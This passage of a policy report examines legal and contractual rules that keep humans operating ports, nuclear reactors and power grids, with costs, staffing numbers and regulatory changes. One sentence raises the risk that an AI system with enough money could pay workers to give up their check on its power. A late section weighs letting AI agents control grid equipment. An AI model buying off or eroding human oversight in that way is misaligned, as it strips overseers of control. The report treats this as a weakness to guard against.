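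The contract's narrower rules do more to keep people at the controls. It bans remotely operated quay cranes. New yard cranes may be remotely operated, but a union member must control the container's vertical and horizontal movement whenever the crane is serving a ship or truck. Software may steady the load and help position it. According to an appendix, people with such aids can work in stacks with gaps of only two inches. The rule doesn't mention reshuffling the stacks when no ship or truck is waiting, which automated cranes elsewhere often do at night.

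Each new yard crane must have at least one operator while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. When it is serving only ships, local negotiators set the number, subject to approval by both national organizations. If a terminal bought 20 cranes and one person could look after five, it would need four operators without the rule and 20 with it. If the terminal were busy around the clock, the 16 extra posts would take about 80 workers. At the current top rate of $54 an hour and 2,000 hours each, their basic pay would total about $8.6 million a year.

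Clerks have even stronger protection. Employers may not use automation, artificial intelligence or quantum computing for clerical work, and clerks must watch every truck pass the gate in real time. Union members also keep the job of repairing the cranes and other equipment they have traditionally maintained, even if it switches from diesel to batteries or hydrogen. Repair may be the most useful of these jobs as a human chokepoint, because automated cranes also break down.

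### How employers can introduce a machine

An employer that wants new technology must write to the union before buying it, describing the effects on safety and productivity and proposing how many people will work with it. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree. If they fail, a national committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to settle the dispute. If the committee also fails, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearing. The process can take about seven months plus the hearing, unless both sides agree to extend it.

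The union can delay a semi-automated machine but cannot always veto it. Fortune (2024) quoted a clause from the previous contract that barred semi-automated equipment until both parties agreed on staffing and protections. Under the corresponding clause in the new contract, employers can also seek to introduce such equipment through the review procedure and its binding arbitration.

The union can ask for an audit of any technology that has been through the review. A terminal that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day into a local fund that supplements dockworkers' wages. That adds up to $3.65 million a year, less than half of what the terminal with 20 cranes would save by ignoring the staffing rule. The real deterrent is that the union, despite the contract's ban on strikes, can stop work if the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation.

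### The strike and the pay rise

The ILA closed the East and Gulf Coast ports with a strike on October 1, 2024, after employers had offered raises of nearly 50 percent over six years. The strike ended on October 3 with a tentative agreement on a 62 percent raise, and the two sides had until mid-January to settle automation, according to Lloyd's List (2025). The top basic wage is rising from $39 an hour to $63 in the contract's last year, an increase of $48,000 a year for someone who works 2,000 hours.

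Talks on automation collapsed in November over employers' proposals for semi-automated equipment, JOC (2024) reported. In December, President-elect Trump met the union's leaders and backed their position. The two sides reached a deal in January, and nearly 99 percent of members who voted approved it, according to the ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen’s Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025). The raise ended the strike, and the automation clauses came out of later talks, held under the threat of another strike and with Trump's support for the union. The clauses therefore cannot be priced separately.

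A labor shortage had little to do with the dispute. *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024), published by the employers' group USMX, argues that most ports have no new land and can grow only by stacking containers more densely. Well-paid dock jobs attract plenty of applicants. When the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach held a lottery for 3,000 casual jobs in 2004, several hundred thousand people entered. The contract shows that a strong union can win a rule requiring human operators, but that rule has not yet been in force during a labor shortage.

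### The West Coast sold the right to automate

The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), which represents West Coast dockworkers, took the opposite course. In 1960 it agreed to let employers introduce machinery and drop old work rules in return for about $5 million a year, paid into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Under the current contract, the union may not interfere with labor-saving devices and accepts that robotic terminals will displace workers, according to the employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA).

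Several terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated their yards. In 2023 the union won a rule on how many mechanics work at automated terminals but had little success reversing its earlier concessions, S&P Global reported. The Economic Roundtable, with union funding, estimated that automation at two terminals had eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year. A report for the employers found that paid hours at the same terminals had risen by more than 30 percent since 2015. Both could be right, since automation may have let the terminals attract more cargo while using fewer people per container.

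A small group of workers can still disrupt these ports. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen, who control the gates and make up roughly 2 percent of the workforce, were negotiating a new contract. Employers said a strike by the watchmen would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the two ports' cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). The two sides reached a tentative deal on November 21, according to Reuters' *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026).

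### Qingdao, Busan and Nagoya

Qingdao, in eastern China, opened a terminal in 2017 with driverless vehicles, automatic yard cranes and remotely controlled quay cranes. The port said that nine people in a control room could do work that had taken about 60, and that labor costs had fallen by 70 percent. These figures leave out lashers and many maintenance workers. Tianjin opened a similar terminal in 2021 and also reported needing far fewer people.

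Both ports presented the projects mainly as a way to cut costs and work faster, and the Chinese government promoted them as examples of national technology. Dockworkers had no way to demand a contract like the ILA's, because China allows only unions that belong to a federation led by the Communist Party, and its law does not protect the right to strike.

Busan, South Korea's largest port, opened its first terminal automated from quay to yard in April 2024. The terminal has remotely controlled quay cranes and about 60 driverless vehicles. Running 60 conventional vehicles around the clock would take roughly 300 drivers, although a terminal with drivers might need fewer vehicles. The government wanted to keep up with automated ports in China and Europe, and the terminal ordered its cranes from Korean manufacturers. The shrinking workforce was a supporting argument for automation, as it was in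 South Korea's factories.

Busan's dockworkers gave up some of their power before the port automated. Their union once had the exclusive right to supply labor at the port's older general-cargo piers, but in 2007 the government ended that right at several of them. Workers who joined the terminal companies' payrolls were guaranteed their pay and a job until retirement age, and those who left received compensation. The union has since tried to protect jobs as terminals automate, but the Hyundai union's fight against robots has drawn more attention.

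The labor shortage is a more prominent motive in Japan. Nagoya's Tobishima South terminal opened in 2005 and was among the first to automate yard cranes that run on rubber tires. The cranes stack containers by themselves, and an operator in an office takes over to load or unload a truck. One operator can serve several cranes, which saves labor in the same way as Norway's remote towers. Under a program it calls the "AI terminal that supports people," the Japanese government now pays up to a third of the cost of remote-control equipment at other ports, citing the aging workforce as well as productivity.

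Under Japan's prior consultation system, employers discuss changes that affect port jobs with the dockworkers' unions before making them. The system has helped keep automation gradual. But in 1997 the United States imposed fees of $100,000 on Japanese container ships each time they called at an American port, arguing that the system let Japan's port employers' association obstruct foreign shipping lines. Japan agreed to reform the system. A country that depends on trade may therefore face foreign pressure to weaken a port mandate, even if its own employers accept it.

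### Hamburg

Hamburg's Altenwerder terminal has used driverless vehicles and automatic yard cranes since 2002, but people still drove its quay cranes from cabs on the cranes. The terminal's operator, HHLA, is replacing all 14 quay cranes with remotely controlled ones by 2030. It had received six by April 2026, according to HHLA's *Three additional remote-controlled container gantry cranes for CTA* (2026). HHLA's *Innovative leap in the Port of Hamburg* (2026) reports that about 70 crane operators had completed training to work from an office. Staffing 14 cranes with one operator each would take 70 people, at five workers per post. Moving the operators indoors does not by itself reduce staffing, but it makes it possible to assign several cranes to one person later.

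HHLA, which has about 6,500 employees across the company, is also introducing driverless vehicles at Burchardkai, its largest terminal, where jobs are more at risk. In February 2025 the company and the union ver.di signed an agreement that rules out compulsory layoffs until 2036 (HANSA, *HHLA gives employees guaranteed employment until 2036*). In exchange, HHLA can automate and move workers between terminals. The works council had already decided that blocking automation would make the company less competitive and eventually lead to job losses, according to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2021), a foundation linked to German unions.

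HHLA, which has lost market share to other northern European ports, says it is automating to become more competitive. The Hamburg Port Authority lists the need for skilled workers as one of several pressures, along with climate policy, energy supply and technology. But an aging workforce makes the no-layoffs promise easier to keep. If 3 percent of employees left each year and HHLA replaced none of them, the workforce would fall from 6,500 to about 4,650 by 2036 without layoffs.

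The transition has gone badly so far. *Hamburg terminal disruptions hit throughput* (Strong, 2026) reports that HHLA's Hamburg terminals handled 4.2 million standard container units in the first nine months of 2026, 7.7 percent fewer than a year earlier. Operating profit in the container business fell by 51 percent. The company blamed the introduction of further automation, strikes, bad weather and changes in trade. It has since rescheduled some automation projects and cut its investment plans.

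The figures do not show how much of the decline automation caused. HHLA (2026) reported that winter weather restricted the terminals early in the year. Dockworkers also struck at German ports in August and September, and at least the August strike was over pay, according to The Maritime Executive's *German Seaports Paralyzed by Daylong Strike Over Contract Impasse*. The agreement on automation had protected jobs but left wages to separate negotiations, so it did not prevent a strike over pay.

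### Are automated terminals more productive?

The International Transport Forum concluded that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones. According to Freight News' summary, a port's organization, specialization, location and size matter more than its level of automation. ECTRI's *New CENIT report on Automated Container Terminals* says the Spanish research center CENIT found that recent data pointed to lower productivity. But PortNews' *Automation?* notes that two international dockworkers' federations commissioned a CENIT study of automated terminals. The Forum's report is better evidence because neither unions nor employers paid for it.

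Whether automated cranes are more productive also depends on how productivity is measured. Shipping lines care about how many containers a crane moves in an hour, because a ship in port earns nothing. Terminal owners also care about the cost of each move. Suppose a conventional crane makes 30 moves an hour with 15 workers, while an automated one makes 27 with six. The ship waits longer, but output per worker rises from 2 to 4.5 moves an hour. In 2018 the consulting firm McKinsey found a similar pattern. Automated ports had cut operating costs by 15 to 35 percent, but their productivity had fallen by 7 to 15 percent, and many had earned poor returns on their investment.

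At Qingdao, the main counterexample, cranes have averaged around 60 containers an hour on record runs, about twice the usual rate elsewhere. Ports choose which runs to publicize. Qingdao was also built for automation from the start, while Hamburg has to convert a working terminal. Still, Qingdao shows that automated terminals do not have to be slow, and the Forum's findings are now five years old.

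If automated terminals are no faster than conventional ones, the ILA's contract costs the economy less than its critics suggest. The main cost is the wages employers could have saved by automating, and importers may never notice a difference. That could change as the technology improves. By 2030, employers may be able to point to terminals on the American West Coast, as well as in Asia, that are both faster and cheaper to run than their own.

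### Contract or law?

A union contract, unlike a law, has an expiration date. Federal Maritime Commission filings for the *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement* show that employers and the union have renewed or extended their contract repeatedly since 2004, sometimes for only a few months while they argued. Employers can ask for changes at each renewal, and anyone planning to automate a terminal knows when the next one is due. The union can also demand more at renewal, and in 2025 it kept its ban on full automation.

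The parties can also amend a contract without public debate whenever they both agree. Dockworkers have often sold their control over work for money or security. East Coast dockworkers did this when containers replaced loose cargo. In 1960 an arbitration board ordered shipping lines to pay up to $1 a ton on containers that union members had not packed. Payments of this kind still supplement dockworkers' wages and pay for their health care, but most of the jobs have disappeared.

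Demographic decline makes such a buyout easier. A union whose members are mostly near retirement can accept fewer future jobs in exchange for better pay or a guarantee against layoffs, and the people who would have filled those jobs have no vote. When Rotterdam's terminals automated, unions asked for a nine-year freeze on layoffs and settled for about four years (Morris 2015). They were bargaining only over who would bear the cost of automation. Such buyouts are a serious weakness for AI safety, because a company or an AI system with enough money could pay workers to give up their check on its power.

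A law is harder for employers to remove than a contract rule because dockworkers cannot trade it away in bargaining. Since 1972, Belgian law has reserved dock work in port areas for recognized dockworkers. Belgium loosened the system after the European Commission challenged it. In 2021, however, the EU's highest court accepted that a country may have such a rule if it serves safety and is no stricter than necessary. The law controls who does the work but does not ban machines. In a student thesis, Harbi notes that Antwerp and Rotterdam have automated to different degrees for three decades, although their labor and capital costs are about the same. The Belgian law may be part of the reason.

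American law gives dockworkers only modest support. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 set aside $3 billion to clean up ports and limited the equipment it would pay for to "human-operated equipment or human-maintained technology," but a terminal could still automate with its own money.

While it lasts, however, a contract can be easier to enforce than a law. The Federal Railroad Administration stopped enforcing its certification rule for signal workers before it had proposed to repeal it. Dockworkers do not depend on an inspector, because they see which machines arrive and can refuse to work. But they enforce their contract only as long as it benefits them, and they cannot enforce it at a terminal where their union has no members. A statute that required human operators and let workers enforce it themselves would avoid some of these weaknesses, because it would outlast each contract and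 a union could not bargain it away.

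## Nuclear plants: licensed operators in the control room

The U.S. government keeps people at the controls of nuclear plants by law, whereas American dockworkers do so at ports by threatening to strike. It examines each control-room operator and sets the minimum number on duty. This is probably the strictest human-operation mandate in civilian industry. In September 1994, a supervisor at the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey stepped into the office next door for about 18 seconds, leaving the control room without a senior operator. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) lists this as a breach of the legal minimum. It also lists a lapse of about four minutes at Shearon Harris in North Carolina, when both reactor operators left the control room and only one senior operator and three unlicensed colleagues remained to watch the reactor.

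### What only a licensed operator may do

Operators hold one of two levels of license. A reactor operator may work the controls, meaning any equipment that directly changes the reactor's power. A senior reactor operator may also direct other operators, and in an emergency only a senior operator can approve departing from the terms of the plant's license. Trainees may work the controls only while a licensed operator supervises them. Staff need the consent of the licensed operator at the controls to use other equipment that could affect the reactor's power.

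Automatic systems can shut a reactor down, but only a licensed person may start it again. Existing plants are not allowed to let a signal from the grid adjust their output automatically, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). If the operators walked out, the reactor might run until a fault shut it down, and then nobody left at the plant could lawfully restart it. French operators have used their control of reactors in labor disputes, lowering the output of several during strikes over pensions in early 2023.

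The American minimum is in a regulation known as 10 CFR 50.54(m). When all the reactors at a site are running, each shift must include:

| Site | Senior operators | Operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two reactors, one control room | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Two reactors, two control rooms | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Three reactors, two control rooms | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Three reactors, three control rooms | 4 | 6 | 10 |

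One senior operator must always be in the control room of a running reactor, and another licensed person must be at the controls. The NRC began requiring a second senior operator in 1980, the year after operators at Three Mile Island misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling, which led to a partial meltdown. The agency wanted one senior operator to stay in the control room while the shift supervisor moved around the site, and it made the requirement a general staffing rule on July 11, 1983. Plants also need people for the fire brigade and emergency response, although NRC's *Issue 175* notes that the agency encouraged plants to let one senior operator double as the shift's technical advisor.

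### Four posts, 24 people

Keeping four licensed people on duty around the clock takes 35,040 hours of work a year. Someone who works a 40-hour week and is away for six weeks a year for vacation, holidays and illness works 1,840 hours. At that rate, the plant would need 19 people, or about five for each post.

But licensed operators also spend about one week in every five or six in the classroom or simulator. That leaves each of them roughly 1,500 hours a year on shift, so the plant needs about 23 people, or in practice 24, in six crews of four. Most plants have more, because they put extra operators on each shift and employ license holders as instructors and managers. Two reactors that share a control room need only 30 people in six crews, or 15 per reactor.

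Training a new operator takes about 18 months to two years, and most candidates have already worked at the plant for years in jobs that need no license. They must pass a written exam, a simulator test and a practical test around the plant. The license covers only the reactors named on it, so a senior operator from Georgia can't fill a vacancy in Michigan without further training and a new license. The license lasts six years, and holders must pass regular tests and work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep it active, so a retired operator can't return at short notice.

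The NRC has made operator licensing somewhat easier. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026) describes how the agency merged a test of general reactor knowledge into each plant's own exam and changed the grading of the operating test to better reflect how much each mistake matters for safety.

### Who will fill the posts?

Around 2010 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, warned that nearly 40 percent of nuclear workers would be eligible to retire within about five years. Many did retire, but plants replaced them. The industry also came to need fewer workers, as 13 reactors closed between 2013 and 2022, most because they were losing money or needed expensive repairs.

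The age of the workforce is still a problem. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that in advanced economies, about 1.7 nuclear workers were nearing retirement for every young person entering the field. American reactor operators earn around $120,000 a year, usually without needing a degree, so low pay is not an obvious reason for any shortage. Plants have long recruited people the U.S. Navy trained to run reactors on submarines and aircraft carriers.

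The largest hiring forecasts depend on how much the industry builds. In 2024 the US Department of Energy estimated that tripling the country's nuclear capacity by 2050 would take about 375,000 additional workers. Most would build plants or make parts, and few would work in control rooms.

France expects a similar surge in hiring. In 2023 its nuclear suppliers' association, GIFEN, forecast that core nuclear occupations would grow from about 125,000 full-time-equivalent jobs to 155,000 in ten years, and that employers would have to hire about 60,000 people. About half would replace people who leave, so an aging workforce explains at most about half of the hiring. The rest would be needed because France plans to build new reactors after decades of ordering very few.

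Japan's problem is that many operators lack experience. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the country shut down its reactors for safety reviews, and none ran between September 2013 and August 2015. Some stayed shut far longer. Onagawa 2 restarted in October 2024, so someone who joined the plant at 22 just after the disaster would have been about 35 when they first saw it run. At several plants still waiting to restart in the early 2020s, roughly a third to a half of the operators had never run a live reactor.

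Power companies kept training these operators on simulators and sent some to coal and gas plants to get used to the heat, noise and vibration of working machinery, which a simulator can't fully reproduce. The industry also became less attractive to graduates. Attendance at its main job fairs fell from about 1,900 students in the year before the disaster to fewer than 500 in the year after. Population decline will make recruitment harder, but the shutdowns and the damage to the industry's reputation caused the gap in experience, which can leave posts filled by qualified people who have never done the job.

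### One control room for twelve reactors

The 1983 table covers up to three reactors, with no more than two run from one control room. NuScale, an American company, designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors run from a single room. It tested crews in a simulator on simultaneous problems at several reactors, and in 2021 the NRC accepted a minimum of three licensed operators for all 12. Six crews would total 18 operators, or 1.5 per reactor, compared with 24 for a conventional one-reactor plant.

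NuScale based its case on automation and on reactors that cool themselves in an accident. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, at first about 6.5 percent of its full thermal power. For a large reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts, that is nearly 200 megawatts, and the fuel melts if pumps or people fail to remove the heat. A microreactor with a thermal power of 15 megawatts has to lose only about one megawatt, which can escape through its walls if it is designed for that.

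The NRC has now written this reasoning into a general rule, Part 53, which took effect on April 29, 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). Applicants for new reactors can choose Part 53 or the older rules. Under Part 53, they propose their own staffing numbers and support them with an analysis of the work. Canada has long done something similar. Dolecki and McRobbie explain in *Minimum Staff Complement* that each Canadian plant's license sets the number and qualifications of staff who must always be on site, and the plant must show that this staff could control, cool and contain the reactor after any credible event.

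Under Part 53, operators still need individual licenses if their plant relies on people to keep an accident under control. If the design can meet the safety criteria without human action, the plant can use "generally licensed reactor operators," according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The company running the plant trains and examines these operators under an NRC-approved program, and they do not take an NRC exam.

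People still have a legal role at both kinds of plant. With a narrow exception, the regulation on eCFR forbids a company to let anyone outside these categories manipulate the controls. The company must also keep to its approved staffing plan until it has permanently shut the reactor and removed the fuel. An engineer no longer has to be on shift. The plan only has to explain how operators will be able to reach someone with a suitable degree or license if they meet a problem that their training did not cover.

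### Remote and autonomous microreactors

Two further proposals would loosen the rules again. This was their position in September 2026, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026):

| Rule | Reactors covered | Change for operators | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | New designs of any size | Staffing based on analysis; general licenses at some plants | In force |
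| Part 57 | Microreactors and others of similar risk | Remote and autonomous operation | Proposed in May 2026; final rule planned for January 26, 2027 |
| Revision of Part 55 | Existing and new plants | More flexible licensing of control-room staff | Proposal due September 14, 2026; final rule planned for March 31, 2027 |

The American Nuclear Society's *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework* reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh has said Part 57 is intended for reactors of up to 100 megawatts of electricity, although the proposal does not state that limit. The proposed rule would let applicants include equipment and procedures for running a reactor remotely or autonomously, according to the NRC's summary. Power Magazine adds that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet. The agency has not settled the details and asked the public specific questions about remote and autonomous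 operation, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026).

The revision of Part 55, the rule on operators' licenses, matters for the large reactors that supply almost a fifth of American electricity. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) lists more flexibility in licensing control-room staff among the revision's aims. Until the NRC finishes these rules, a conventional plant still needs four licensed people on every shift.

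An operator who supervises a fleet of reactors remotely depends on a network, as do the air traffic controllers in Norway's remote towers. Autonomous operation removes even that operator from routine decisions. The NRC judges both arrangements by whether the reactor could harm the public in an accident. A design can easily pass that test and still be well suited to powering an AI that no longer needs people. Some developers are designing small reactors for data centers, and some microreactors are meant to run for five years or more without refueling. People would still have to mine, enrich and deliver the next load of fuel, so a mandate that protected those jobs might last longer than one that kept an operator at each microreactor.

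### Cost, safety and labor

Inherent safety is the legal basis for requiring fewer operators, and cost is the main motive. The NRC promoted Part 53 as a way to make licensing "faster, simpler, and more cost-effective." Nieh told reporters in July 2026 that the agency's rules had "not kept pace with new technologies and our energy needs," according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The program follows a May 2025 executive order requiring the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The agency does not stress a shortage of operators as a reason for the changes.

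The economics of small reactors explain why developers care so much. Suppose a plant employs 24 licensed operators at $200,000 a year each, including benefits, and runs 90 percent of the time. Their cost per megawatt-hour depends almost entirely on the size of the reactor:

| Reactor | Electricity per year (megawatt-hours) | Cost of operators per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megawatts | 7.9 million | about $0.60 |
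| 5 megawatts | 39,000 | about $120 |

The mandate costs almost nothing compared with the price of the electricity from a large plant, but for a microreactor it could cost more than the electricity is worth. Competing plants have few such costs. Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, points out in *Manning Madness* that many small gas plants run with nobody on site and a large 800-megawatt one may have three people on shift.

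If developers sold many microreactors under the old rule, a labor shortage would follow. A thousand of them on separate sites would need 24,000 licensed operators, several times as many as the United States has now. The NRC is loosening the rule before that shortage exists, in response to new technology and political pressure for more electricity. Some members of Congress are uneasy about the pace. In a letter of September 18, 2026, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, they count 27 separate rulemakings and ask whether the NRC has considered the combined effect on safety.

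### How licensing affects a shortage

Licensing makes the mandate easy to enforce. The NRC keeps inspectors at every operating plant, and they can compare the names on a shift with a list of valid licenses. An operator who lets an unlicensed person take the controls risks losing a well-paid career.

The same features make a shortage slow to fix. Higher pay brought applicants back to American regional airlines within two years, and many were already qualified pilots. A nuclear plant that raises pay can attract experienced operators from elsewhere, but it still has to train and license them for its own reactor. It also needs experienced operators to teach the new ones, and taking them off shift to do so makes the shortage worse.

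A plant that is short of operators can use overtime to keep running for a while. Federal rules generally limit operators to an average of 54 hours a week. Covering four posts around the clock takes 672 hours a week, so 13 people could do it within the limit if the plant canceled all training and vacation. A plant with 24 operators could therefore lose 11 and keep running for a few weeks, provided enough of the remaining 13 were senior operators. After that, it would have to resume training or its operators would start to lose their qualifications.

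Regulators have been more willing to relax limits on working hours than requirements for the number of operators. A manager can waive the limits for an individual to deal with a safety or security problem, under conditions set out in the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue*. When the pandemic threatened to leave plants short of staff in 2020, the NRC offered temporary exemptions that let people work up to 86 hours in a week, compared with the usual 72, but it did not change the staffing table. Tired operators are also a safety risk, so the NRC kept the staffing requirement partly by weakening another protection.

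Some owners have chosen to produce less electricity. In 1997 Canada's Ontario Hydro decided to shut seven of its 19 operating reactors, partly to concentrate its skilled staff on repairing problems at the other 12. It replaced much of the lost power by burning more coal, which would be harder in a country that has closed its coal plants.

The NRC could ease future shortages without removing people from the control room by letting one license cover every reactor of the same design. Operators could then move to wherever they were needed. This would help little at today's American plants, which differ in many details, but it would suit fleets of identical small reactors.

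General licenses would shorten the process further, because a company could hold exams whenever it needed staff. But the company with the vacancy would also decide who passes. In France, the state-owned power company EDF has authorized its own operators for decades while the safety regulator checks its system, so the arrangement is not necessarily unsafe. Still, a company that is short of staff, or that would rather not have people in the control room, can weaken its own exam more easily than one run by the state.

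## Power grids: control centers, unstaffed substations and plants run from a distance

Outside nuclear power, few electricity facilities have a legal minimum crew. Most substations and many hydroelectric, wind and gas plants have nobody on site. Operators in control centers run them over communications networks. American rules set qualifications for these operators but not a minimum number of them.

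### Who runs a grid

Power plants have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment. If they produce too little, the frequency of the current drops below its standard value (50 cycles a second in Europe, 60 in the United States), and if it drops too far, plants disconnect to protect themselves. System operators in a control center watch the frequency, the voltage and the load on each line around the clock. They order plants to start or change their output, and decide when crews can switch off a line for repairs.

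Switching happens in substations, where transformers raise or lower the voltage and circuit breakers connect or disconnect lines. An operator at a desk can open a breaker hundreds of kilometers away. Field crews inspect and repair the equipment, and operate by hand whatever can't be controlled remotely.

The fastest grid operations are already automatic. If a branch touches a line, a device in the substation detects the fault and opens a breaker in about a tenth of a second. It often closes the breaker again soon, because most faults on overhead lines clear by themselves. If the fault persists, the breaker opens again and stays open. The operator then routes power around the damaged line and sends a crew. Software also adjusts the output of many power plants every few seconds, without an operator approving each change.

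### How substations lost their staff

An electric railway in Illinois was running a substation without attendants by 1914. Power companies began using remote control in the 1920s, and computers made it much more practical from the 1960s. By the end of the century, most substations in rich countries had no permanent staff. Companies made the change mainly to save wages, while the working-age population was still growing. Keeping one attendant on duty around the clock took about five workers, and an attendant at a quiet substation spent much of the shift waiting.

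TEPCO Power Grid, which serves Tokyo and the surrounding region, has about 1,600 substations and fewer than 20,000 employees. It runs nearly all the substations remotely. Keeping one person in each substation around the clock would take about 8,000 workers, more than two-fifths of the company's staff. The chief electrical engineers who supervise this equipment do not have to stay on site.

China's State Grid, which supplies more than a billion people and has well over a million employees, began moving the monitoring of ordinary substations to regional centers on a large scale only in the early 2010s, and it has kept staff at many of its highest-voltage stations. Keeping two people on duty at all hours at each of 20 substations would take about 200 workers, while a mobile team with four people on duty could cover them all with about 20 workers.

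State Grid also uses wheeled robots to patrol substations, read gauges and look for overheated joints with thermal cameras. Its drones inspect power lines that crews used to check on foot. These machines mostly find faults, and people still do most of the repairs. The company has robots that can connect wires on live distribution lines, but a crew usually sets them up and supervises. The robots save money, keep workers away from high voltage and support China's robot industry. A lack of applicants does not explain their use, because graduates compete for jobs at State Grid.

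### Power plants run from elsewhere

Hydroelectric plants were among the first to operate without on-site staff, because a turbine can start within minutes and needs no fuel deliveries. Companies in Japan, Norway and the Alps have run many of them remotely for decades. Wind and solar farms rarely had their own control rooms. Operators in one center can monitor hundreds of farms and send technicians when something breaks. Small gas plants that run only when demand peaks can also be started remotely, but large gas and coal plants generally keep a crew on site for their boilers, steam turbines and fuel systems.

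Remote operation can make it hard to tell who is in control. In Spain, dozens of wind and solar plants may share one private connection to the grid. A Spanish government investigation found that the owners often hire an engineering firm to run the shared substation, and that some plants connected to it cannot see its measurements. Some of the companies that own these connections had to hire outsiders to collect and analyze their own data. A law requiring "the operator" to be human would have to specify which company is the operator.

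### Merging control centers

Once a control center can reach any substation over a network, a company can merge several centers. Suppose it has three centers, each with four posts staffed around the clock. Filling those 12 posts takes about 60 operators. Replacing the three centers with one that has six posts would halve the number of operators to about 30, and people would still control every substation.

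A merged control center, like Norway's remote tower center, is easier to attack than several scattered ones. American rules limit the harm from losing the building by requiring large grid operators to have a backup that can take over within two hours. Staff can travel there from the main center, so the backup does not need a second full crew.

Merging control centers is hard to reverse. The company would have to recruit and train 30 people to reopen the old centers, and by then the operators who knew the local network might have retired. Companies can save labor by merging centers whether or not they have trouble hiring, so a merger is weak evidence of a labor shortage.

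### Certified operators in the United States

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, under federal oversight. It requires certification for operators who perform real-time tasks essential to the grid's reliability, as the training company HSI explains in *How to get NERC Certified*. NERC's four exams are based on a survey of certified operators' work and cover different combinations of duties, such as running transmission lines and balancing supply with demand. A certificate lasts three years, and renewing it takes 140 to 200 hours of training.

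Unlike a nuclear license, a NERC certificate remains valid when an operator moves to another company, though the operator must then learn the local system. This makes vacancies easier to fill, because companies can hire each other's operators, but it does not increase the total number of certified operators.

About 7,000 people hold a certificate, including some who work as trainers, engineers or managers. If six people share each round-the-clock post, to allow for training, the certificate holders could fill at most about 1,200 posts. Power dispatchers, the closest category in federal statistics, earn a little over $100,000 a year. The median age in the electric power industry is in the low to mid-forties, only slightly above that of all American workers.

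No national vacancy rate exists for system operators, so claims of a shortage are based mostly on employers' accounts and retirement forecasts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects combined employment of power plant operators and dispatchers to fall by about a tenth over a decade, so most openings will be to replace people who leave. Companies may struggle to fill particular night-shift jobs, but these figures do not show a national shortage.

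Unlike the nuclear rules, NERC's rule sets no minimum crew size. It requires only that whoever fills the relevant posts be certified. A company that automated most of the work could therefore cut a shift from six certified operators to two without breaking the certification rule, as long as two could still meet the company's other duties.

European law also requires certified operators, but the grid companies certify their own, as France's nuclear operator does.

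### May an AI agent give the orders?

NERC's standards are based on the assumption that a person is in charge. They define an "operating instruction" as a command by operating personnel, and they require certified people in the posts that perform key tasks. But they do not expressly prohibit an AI agent from opening a breaker, and they already allow conventional software to control equipment. HSI's *AI in the Control Room* notes that NERC's cybersecurity standards were not written for AI that keeps learning or changes frequently. A company would have to decide for itself who approves each new version and how to check it.

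Grid companies mostly describe AI as an adviser. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes tools that give operators recommendations at critical moments. Marc Spieler, a manager at the chipmaker Nvidia, told Utility Dive that humans would remain in the loop "for now."

In Energy Central's *“Human in the loop” isn’t enough* (March 2026), Tom Alrich, an American consultant on grid security, reports that colleagues have been discussing how to let AI agents control grid systems without breaking compliance rules. He opposes this. He would also postpone using AI chatbots as advisers, because an operator might do whatever a persuasive chatbot recommended. He suggests requiring two or three people to agree to the most consequential actions.

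Alrich's main example is a lawsuit that blames a chatbot for a private user's delusions and suicide, which is weak evidence about trained operators at work. But he identifies a real problem with control-room mandates. An operator who approves hundreds of sound recommendations may stop checking them, and each approval would still legally count as a human decision.

Another post on Energy Central, also from March 2026, proposes moving in stages from AI advice to automation of routine and urgent tasks. The EU's AI Act could allow this, since it does not ban full automation. Sharma and Pursiainen want a stricter rule than the Act's, under which AI would need human approval before restoring service or reconfiguring the network.

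### What the Iberian blackout tested

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. The voltage had risen too high, so generators disconnected, which pushed the voltage higher and caused more to disconnect. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, puts the first major loss of generation at 12:32:57. By 12:33:21, Spain's ordinary power lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

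Operators could do little in those 24 seconds because they had to manually switch the shunt reactors, devices that lower the voltage. About 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that the experts want to automate such steps. A rule that let only people do this switching would make another blackout more likely.

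People had more influence in the hours before the collapse, but the qualified operators at the controls did not prevent it. The evening before, a plant that Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid company, had scheduled to help control the voltage became unavailable, and the company did not replace it for the middle of the next day. That left 11 large thermal plants with this duty, fewer than on any other day that year. After the grid began to oscillate at 12:03, operators called up another plant, but it needed an hour and a half to start. Red Eléctrica denies any fault and blames other companies' plants for not holding the voltage down as required.

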